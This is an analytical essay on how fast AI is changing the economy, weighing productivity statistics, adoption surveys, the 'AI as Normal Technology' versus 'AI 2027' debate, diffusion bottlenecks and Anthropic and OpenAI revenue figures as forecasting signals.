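National statistics don't yet show a clear effect of AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, that the effects of AI on overall productivity growth "appear to be small so far". American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread. They also found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market.

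The same paper found AI's effects easier to see on the supply side of the economy. Spending on data centres and their chips has surged, raising the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to affect overall inflation. AI developers' sales have become a noticeable part of the software industry's output. These are real economic changes, but they come from building and selling AI, and they would look much the same for a while even if customers were getting little from what they bought.

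The multiplication suggests a small effect on productivity. Nobody could confidently detect an extra 0.45% a year in a statistic that varies by much more than that from year to year. The Federal Reserve paper is therefore good evidence against a large effect by mid-2026, but only weak evidence against a small one. The paper predicts that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

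OpenAI's data on corporate customers show that usage can grow much faster than evidence of benefit. Chatterji and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, found that the number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The total for firms that already had accounts in June 2025 grew about fourfold, so about half of the increase came from existing customers using the product more.

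But tokens measure how much the model produced, and a longer answer is not necessarily better. The study did not measure productivity. Firms that used ChatGPT Enterprise heavily had higher revenue per employee than other firms, but firms that already had higher revenue per employee were also more likely to adopt it. They had typically spent more on research and organisation beforehand, so successful companies may simply be quicker to buy AI. Although OpenAI has an interest in a more favourable conclusion, the paper warns against equating rapid adoption with "immediate productivity transformation".

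Reports from other companies are less positive. In *AI's anti-change agents*, an Axios article, Peck (2026) quotes a workplace consultant who says individuals report gains but their companies see hardly any results. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what it had achieved. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told clients that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside the technology sector, citing flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at large companies other than the seven biggest technology firms.

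Slok's data don't show that the gain from AI is zero. Flat revenue per worker doesn't show what revenue would have been without AI, and competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers as lower prices. A firm that saves 2% of its employees' time could easily see no change in either of his measures. His figures do rule out a large gain that most big companies have kept for themselves.

Programming is the most promising case, because adoption is high and AI is good at the work. Even there, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases of finished software, since people also have to decide what to build, check it and get others to use it. As with cheaper energy in factories, the saving is limited by the share of the work it applies to. Suppose writing code takes a third of the work and AI makes it three times as fast. The work on each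 release falls by 22%, so the same team can produce about 29% more releases. This limit depends on the present way of working, though, and a team that also used AI to plan and test its products could gain much more.

### Industries that adopt more

The best evidence for a wider effect comes from comparing industries. *Mind the Gap*, a study of AI adoption, finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that adopted more AI. This comparison is a more sensitive test than the national total because a recession or a change in interest rates affects most industries at once, so comparing them partly removes its effect. Faster growth in these industries is also what we should expect if workers are really saving time, as they report.

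But industries that adopt AI quickly also tend to employ more professionals and rely more on software, and they may already have been growing faster before ChatGPT. The ChatGPT Enterprise data show this kind of selection among firms, and it could easily occur among industries too. A convincing test would check whether an industry's growth rose relative to its own earlier trend, and whether it rose most where workers used AI for the most hours. Similar comparisons for computers seemed convincing at first but became less so later.

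I would not dismiss the result on these grounds, though.

Selection bias could exaggerate the effect, but an effect of 1% or 2% in the industries that use AI most would fit both the hours data and the faint signs of an effect in national statistics.

### A channel for better models

Fast uptake is good evidence that people could try AI with little money or effort, and that many found it useful enough to keep using. It also means that later models will reach people quickly. A factory owner in 1910 had to buy new motors to benefit from a better design. But in August 2026, OpenAI made a newer model the default for all free accounts within a week, so hundreds of millions of people got it without having to choose it. Paying developers also switch quickly. Epoch AI found that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models on one popular platform moved to the newest version within two months.

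In early 2026, token use sped up at the same time in firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise on very different dates. If firms were only learning gradually from experience, use should have sped up first among the earliest adopters. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected all customers at once, and better models or new features are the obvious candidates.

The speed of ChatGPT's adoption matters for the future mainly because, if a much more capable model appears, the accounts, payment systems and habits needed to use it will already exist. These would help the software reach people quickly, but they don't make such a model more likely, and they don't reorganise work around it.

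The small effects so far are consistent with two quite different futures. The benefits of AI may build up over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or today's figures may be the early part of a productivity J-curve.

The time saved per hour of AI use is a better way to tell these futures apart than another count of users. The time workers say they saved was about 34% of the hours in which they used AI in both late 2024 and mid-2026, even though the models improved considerably in between. This slightly favours the slower future. However, the survey would be bad at detecting the faster one, because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours saved a week.

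## AI in medicine, criminal justice and other high-stakes work

Organisations tend to adopt AI slowly where a mistake can kill someone or send them to prison. A hospital, for example, can't try out a diagnostic system as casually as a student tries out ChatGPT. Some people infer from this slow adoption that AI will transform society slowly too. This is the reverse of the argument that ChatGPT's rapid growth in users means rapid change, and both arguments are sound only if the speed of adoption is linked to the speed of change.

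The best-known version is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They describe this as their median outcome but give no probabilities.

### Four stages

The essay divides technological change into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

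| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation, meaning products built on those methods | An AI code editor | Testing in real conditions, and know-how that organisations never wrote down |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn a product and change their habits |
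| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation of software | Changes to organisations, laws and social norms |

A jump in the first stage therefore doesn't necessarily cause a jump in the last. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall, which language models are good at. Preparing a legal filing also takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a good one, so it is much harder to show that a model does it well.

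### The sepsis tool

Epic, which makes hospital records software, built a tool to predict which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

One of the sepsis tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this input predicts sepsis very well, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect it. Suppose the records contain 100 sepsis cases, and in 60 of them the patient was already on antibiotics when the tool made its prediction. The tool can flag all 60 without learning anything about the disease, and a test on those records will count them as successes. On a ward those 60 alerts are useless, since the doctors already suspect sepsis. The tool could help only with the other 40, and it may have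 learned very little about them.

This is a good reason for hospitals to be careful, but these hospitals were using the tool despite its flaw. They adopted it fast enough to do harm, without getting the benefit.

### Risk scores

Criminal justice is better evidence of slow uptake. *Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors, lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. Some estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime or that a parent will mistreat a child. Most use regression, a decades-old technique that in effect adds up weighted points for a few facts, such as age and previous arrests. Few use random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and none use transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT.

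Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this lag largely to safety. People can inspect a formula with ten inputs, while a complex model may fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Another possible explanation is that a person's future conduct is so hard to predict that a bigger model does hardly better than regression. Courts would then lose little by keeping their old formulas, and doing so would not be evidence of a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about elections, arguing that teams of trained people with simple tools are already close to the limit of how well anyone can forecast them.

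High stakes don't always keep automation out. High-speed automated trading was already common by the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices that it probably contributed to. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers only after the crash, to pause trading when prices move too fast. Traders stood to make a lot of money from automation, and they didn't need approval from a body like a hospital board.

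### Self-driving cars

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice. Better software can drive in harder conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. But this loop took over two decades, because developers could not safely put each new version on many more roads than the last.

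In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for such delays: developers must wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects. Some of these failures are hard to imagine in advance. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, describes Waymo robotaxis that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, about two decades into the technology's development.

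*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. It objects that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If today's AI learns slowly because it needs far more examples than a person does, future systems may need fewer, and the two decades spent developing self-driving cars would be no guide to how long those systems will take to learn.

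This is a fair point about learning, but a company must also show that its cars are safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. If a new system is exactly as dangerous, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without a fatal crash is $e^{-n/10^8}$. For a clean record to be good evidence that the system is safer, this chance should be below 5%, which requires

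$$n > 10^8 \times \ln 20 \approx 300 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to gather enough evidence on fatal crashes. With 10,000 cars it would take about seven weeks, but the company would need permission to run that many before it had the evidence. Faster learning doesn't reduce the amount of driving required. Minor crashes are far more frequent than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to fatal crashes. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites a 2016 paper on this problem and concludes from it that regulators will need measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

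Even good statistics might not settle the matter. Schneier quotes the objection that a drug company can't avoid the rules on clinical trials by arguing that cancer patients would have died anyway. He finds both this objection and the opposing case compelling, and expects public policy to be hard to work out.

Cautious self-driving companies seem to have done better commercially. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. But this is a small sample, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could also afford to wait.

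### Do the boldest set the pace?

The AI Futures Project thinks the essay covers only the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in the 2010s needed meetings, a contract worth millions, IT staff and training sessions, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything looks wrong. Courts may not let a language model choose a defendant's sentence, but lawyers already use such models, and judges have discovered this when filings cited cases that don't exist.

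Whether aggressive companies win depends on who can stop them. *Lab vs. Life* cites Uber's disregard for taxi laws as a way such companies might outcompete those that follow the rules. Passengers liked the service, and regulators struggled to keep up. But Uber gained nothing from its carelessness with self-driving cars, because a fatal crash is hard to defend and a state can take cars off its roads. A hospital that ignored the rules on medical devices would be in the same position as Uber with its self-driving cars, while a small software firm that let AI write most of its code would be closer to Uber with its taxi service.

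### What the surveys counted

The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also reports that AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

A survey by the American Medical Association suggests that the 76% figure for doctors is much too high. Most doctors in that survey used AI, but this included chores such as transcribing dictated notes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys don't strictly contradict each other, because "clinical decisions" could include much more than diagnosis, such as checking a drug dose. But the narrower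 question about diagnosis is a better test of the claim that doctors now routinely consult AI about their patients. The AI Futures Project says that one of its members, a doctor, finds 76% about right, but he works in the San Francisco Bay Area, which isn't a typical place.

The figure for lawyers is suspicious for a different reason, which is how fast it rose. Going from 19% to 79% in a year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% means a growth rate $r$ of about 2.8, nearly three times the rate for hybrid corn in Iowa and six times the rate for television. People could perhaps start trying a free website that quickly, but firms could not change how they work in a year. Part of the jump may also reflect a change in who answered or in what the question covered.

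The figure for programmers is plausible, since computing jobs have some of the highest adoption rates. The figure for government employees looks high compared with the 39% of all American workers who used generative AI for work in a given week in mid-2026, though government staff do more desk work than most. The AI Futures Project also predicted that its figures would only rise, and use at work has kept rising among American workers as a whole.

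### Does informal use count?

When doctors consult chatbots informally, whether or not their hospital approves, that counts as diffusion among doctors but not among hospitals. The hospital still schedules the same appointments and employs the same staff, and the doctors remain liable for mistakes. The chatbot probably helps by catching an occasional error, which is valuable and, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, doesn't require it to be very reliable.

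The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one sitting. Some commentators suspected that the American government had set its April 2025 tariffs this way, because popular chatbots recommended much the same formula. The government denied it. The general point is right, since a single conversation can change a treatment or a national policy. But a large effect is not necessarily beneficial, and the tariff formula made no economic sense, so the example is a weak argument for rapid adoption.

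Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think diffusion feels much faster because people must now decide about every new use as soon as they hear of it.

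Use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 and let ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This weakens the argument that people are slow to adopt AI. However, the obstacle in that case was a menu, which OpenAI could remove in a single release, and it can't remove malpractice law that way.

### Can the slowest part hold back the rest?

Suppose a hospital takes 100 days to introduce a new treatment, 80 of them for desk work and 20 for a safety review whose length the law fixes. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the whole process takes 28 days and is 3.6 times as fast as before. If AI did the desk work instantly, the review would still take 20 days, so the process can speed up at most fivefold. In general, if a share $s$ of the time can't shrink and the rest becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

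$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

which can never exceed $1/s$. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Speed-up of everything else | Overall speed-up if 20% is fixed | Overall speed-up if 50% is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 2.0 times |
| No limit | 5 times | 2 times |

Review adds to the time a hospital takes to introduce each treatment. But a hospital with enough reviewers can review ten treatments at once, so review need not limit how many it introduces.

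For a whole economy, the answer depends on what people want to buy and whether workers can change jobs. Suppose AI makes 80 of every 100 workers ten times as productive but can't improve the work of the other 20, say nurses.

- If people are content with more of whatever has become cheap, output rises 8.2-fold when measured at the old prices.
- If people want nursing and everything else in fixed proportions, and anyone can become a nurse, output rises 3.6-fold. About 71 of the 100 workers end up as nurses.
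- If people want fixed proportions and nobody else can become a nurse, useful output doesn't rise at all.

A slow sector can hold back total output, and licensing rules that keep newcomers out make the problem worse. But the limit may be too loose to rule out transformative change. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, output can grow at most fivefold, which in principle leaves room for about six years of explosive growth at 30% a year. If half the work can't be sped up, output can only double, which takes less than three years at that rate. Slow adoption in hospitals therefore implies a slow transformation only if the slow part of the economy is large, or if the faster parts can't do without it.

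Everyone involved also has much more reason to shorten a bottleneck when it takes up more of the total time. In the hospital example, the safety review's share rises from 20% to 71%.

### Could AI clear its own path?

Past delays are a guide to future ones only if the obstacles stay as difficult. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to overcome many of these obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape and helping people build robots and refit factories. *Lab vs. Life* suggests a milder version of this, in which AI adapts itself to existing jobs.

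This is plausible for obstacles that come from a shortage of skill or labour. A capable AI system might have spotted the antibiotics problem in the sepsis tool before any hospital used it, and it could draft an application to a regulator in an afternoon. It can do less to shorten trials that need time to produce results. A trial that has to show whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, although better predictions could mean fewer failed trials. Where people disagree about who should bear a risk or pay for a change, a better design may not help at all. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

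In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They therefore predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. Disappointment with GPT-5 apparently won them converts, but it should not have, because their prediction doesn't depend on capabilities stalling. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticize the opposing view more sharply, comparing AGI as its enthusiasts imagine it to the alchemists' universal solvent, which would dissolve everything tiresome about human institutions and leave only progress.

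The adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario, though, are AI companies, governments and armed forces, so it doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI quickly. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so few of the delays described in this section apply to their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious omission if armed forces are among the boldest adopters.

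In November 2025 the two teams wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but their forecasts still differed. The *AI 2027* team expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI systems automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out its recommendations for governments. In that scenario the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Economic growth is still "roughly doubling every year", according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

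Superintelligence might well remove obstacles that delayed earlier technologies, but this can't be evidence that superintelligence is near, because the argument assumes that it already exists. Nor can the history of slow change in hospitals show that it is far off. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers are nowhere close to building a system that can improve itself, and that such a system would not lead to superintelligence anyway. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

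## AI company revenue as a forecasting signal

Revenue is better evidence than a user count because it shows that customers value a product enough to pay for it. AI developers also charge many customers by usage, so those customers stop paying when they stop using the model. Buyers of the electric knife paid once, whether or not they kept using it.

Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year since 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited this growth in a dispute about why AI has not changed the economy more.

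### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He pointed out that firms hire people all the time and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, although hiring is slow and risky. He argued that AI should be easier to adopt because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes and its copies can share what they know. A firm can also test one model before using many copies of it, whereas each new employee is a separate risk. Patel concluded that if AI could do the work, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people.

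His own business was an example. For years he had tried to use language models for simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. They did "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he couldn't coach them to improve the way he could coach an employee, so he still hired people.

Amodei agreed that AI had not reached AGI, but he thought diffusion also caused a real delay. He described two fast exponentials, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can set it up very easily, but a large food company adopts such tools many months later than start-ups do, because it needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and its leaders have to explain the cost to the managers below them. He described what he saw among customers as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast".

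Patel's comparison leaves out that firms already have contracts, payrolls, training and rules about who is liable for mistakes for their employees, and must work out new versions of these for AI. That doesn't explain his own case, though, since he needed nobody's approval and still found the models inadequate. Amodei's example is also convincing, because Claude Code is the same product for a start-up and a food company, so the model can't be the reason one adopts it later than the other. If even small firms with no approval process avoid AI for some task, the model probably isn't good enough, but if small firms use it and large ones don't, the obstacle is probably slow diffusion.

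Revenue supports Amodei's claim that adoption is fast, but it also shows that AI is far from replacing workers in general. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion, which is about 0.2% of the wages Patel mentioned. If AI did work for a tenth of what people charge, that revenue would correspond to about 2% of paid work.

### The revenue figures

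Anthropic's figures became much more reliable on 26 October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). The yearly figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and the quarterly ones from its article on the amended prospectus, *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI is still private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes its third-quarter figure to an unnamed person familiar with an investor call, and the figures for the two earlier quarters are calculated from the growth rates that person gave.

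| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | about $9 billion | Run rate | Company statement |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | over $30 billion | Run rate | Company statement |
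| Anthropic, May 2026 | over $47 billion | Run rate | Company statement |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2025 | about $3.5 billion | Booked | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.8 billion | Booked | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Booked | Unnamed source |
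| OpenAI, September 2026 | about $50 billion | Run rate | Press reports of what it told investors |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Run rate | Press report |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's run-rate statements on his blog. According to a report he quotes, which is based on an unnamed source, Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying a month of subscriptions by 12, and adding the two.

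For a fast-growing company, the run rate at the end of a year is much higher than the revenue booked during it. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of $g$ a year and the final run rate is $R$, booked revenue is

$$B = R \times \frac{1 - 1/g}{\ln g}$$

When revenue grows tenfold in a year, booked revenue $B$ is 39% of $R$. Amodei told Patel that revenue grew from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024, which implies that about $390 million was booked. The filing gives $386 million.

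Willison argued that Anthropic's run rates deserved some trust because lying to investors about them would be fraud, and the prospectus would eventually reveal the truth. The prospectus supports his argument. It shows second-quarter 2026 revenue equivalent to $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion run rate Anthropic announced in May, the middle of that quarter.

Figures from unnamed sources need more care. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from late September, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But OpenAI told investors that month that its run rate was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The lower figure fits the accounts much better. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is an average rate of $40 billion a year, and growth of 50% a quarter would bring that rate to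 about $49 billion by the end of September.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $80 under OpenAI's.

### One quarter is a poor guide

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. But the differences between the totals in the filings show that growth had been about as slow at the end of 2025.

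| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | The same growth over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | 5-fold |
| First of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | 29-fold |
| Second of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 145% | 36-fold |
| Third of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 5-fold |

A forecast extrapolated from the fourth quarter of 2025 would have been far too low for 2026, and one extrapolated from the second quarter of 2026 would have been far too high for the next quarter. OpenAI's growth has also been uneven. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, but its run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

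### From revenue to a date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project nevertheless uses revenue to forecast AI capabilities. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach several milestones on the way to superintelligence. The first is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group added revenue as one of three ways to estimate how capable such a system would have to be.

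The method uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into one number for each model. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range, because strong models all score close to 100% on an easy test and weak ones close to zero on a hard one. Epoch AI therefore estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a curve of this form:

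$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. The size of a point is a convention, like the size of a degree of temperature. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and its o3 scored about 147 in April 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since o1-mini.

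The AI Futures Project goes from revenue to a date in five steps:

1. It fits the revenue of the leading AI developer to the ECI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.
2. It assumes that growth will slow. At the current 15 points a year, the fit implies tenfold growth every year, but the forecasters use 5 to 7 times a year as their median.
3. The forecasters guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first achieves an Automated Coder.
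4. They use the fitted curve to convert that revenue into an ECI score.
5. Their wider model, which includes computing power and AI's own help with research, predicts when AI will reach that score.

The third step is the hardest. In the discussion under the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one suggested sign of progress was AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers. Suppose there are 30 million of them, earning $50,000 a year on average, for a total of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow 22-fold. At sixfold growth a year, that takes

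$$\frac{\ln 22}{\ln 6} \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

which is around May 2028. At 15 points a year, the ECI would by then have risen from 161, its level in August 2026, to about 187.

But AI might do all that programming for a tenth of what engineers earn. The revenue threshold would then be $150 billion, and the same calculation gives early 2027. Cheaper software could also raise demand so much that revenue passed $1.5 trillion while people still did essential parts of the work. Revenue alone doesn't show which of these is happening.

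The fit between revenue and capability is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year while the ECI rose about 15 points a year, so revenue would have grown tenfold per 15 points whether or not one caused the other. If capability closely determined revenue, the two should also speed up and slow down together. But the ECI rose fairly steadily while Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth went from 48% to 145% and back to 47%. Capability surely matters to customers, but it doesn't explain when revenue growth sped up or slowed down.

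The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and that it may not be an exponential function of the ECI. They give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding than to revenue. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, is somewhat more confident because all three of their methods gave similar dates. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be, because the same few people chose the assumptions for all three methods and how to weight them.

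In November 2026, eight days after Anthropic reported slower growth, the AI Futures Project released an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The slowdown had apparently not made the project's forecast more cautious.

### Nine trillion dollars

Extrapolating Anthropic's revenue for a few years gives numbers too large for the present economy. The table starts from the company's run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025.

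| End of year | Tenfold growth a year | Sixfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $90 billion | $54 billion |
| 2027 | $900 billion | $324 billion |
| 2028 | $9 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $90 trillion | $12 trillion |
| 2030 | $900 trillion | $70 trillion |

If its revenue grew tenfold a year, one company would take in $9 trillion a year by the end of 2028, almost a fifth of the $50 trillion that employers now pay in wages. Its revenue would pass world output, about $120 trillion a year, in early 2030. Sixfold growth would delay that by only about 14 months. So either revenue growth slows a great deal within a few years, or the economy becomes very different.

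Anthropic was ahead of both columns in the third quarter of 2026. Its run rate would be about $80 billion at the end of the year even with no growth after September. Assuming sixfold growth for 2026 would therefore have been too cautious, but this doesn't make the later rows more likely, because the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to predict this early. Treating the $9 trillion as a forecast already assumes that customers will find $9 trillion worth of work for AI, so the figure can't also be evidence that AI will transform the economy.

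Amodei did not plan on tenfold growth either. He told Patel that "the GDP is only so large" and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. A company has to order computing capacity a year or two in advance. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of capacity for the end of 2027 and its revenue turned out to be $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would be just as ruinous if the company had planned for tenfold. He therefore bought enough capacity to support hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue.

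Anthropic is still making a very large bet. By November 2026 it had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. This is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, although the commitments run until 2045.

### Other reasons revenue rises

Revenue is price multiplied by the quantity sold, and both can change while the model stays the same. If a company halves its price and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by 50%. If they use the same amount, revenue falls by half, although they get as much done as before. OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively. In October 2026 it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

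One company's revenue can also rise at another's expense. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that by late 2025 Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models and OpenAI had 25%, down from 50% in 2023, but it doesn't say who measured these shares. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold and OpenAI's almost threefold. Their combined revenue grew about five and a half times, less than half as fast as Anthropic's alone. Combined revenue is a better measure of demand for AI, even with the differences in accounting. Tracking only the leading company's revenue will exaggerate growth whenever a rival is overtaking the old leader, as Anthropic did in 2026.

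Much of the money also comes from a few kinds of customer. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that coding accounts for much of the company's revenue. Programmers can test an AI's work by running it and can start using a tool without asking many people, so their spending is a poor guide to what hospitals or factories will buy.

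Limited computing capacity can make revenue understate demand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to sell it all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. This helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. When a company can sell everything its computers produce, its revenue partly measures how quickly it can get more computers.

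Some spending is also experimental. A company may give its staff an AI budget because it fears being left behind, then cut it a year later if the results disappoint. Other AI developers buy Claude's answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, it is an open question how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from distillation.

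Anthropic's figures on returning customers suggest that experiments are not the main explanation for the growth. It reported *net revenue retention* of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the twelve months, so perhaps 70% of it came from customers who were paying the year before. Customers rarely increase their spending ninefold on a product that doesn't work. But the retention figure also includes firms that moved from a small trial to a large one, and most returning customers have yet to decide whether to keep spending at the new level.

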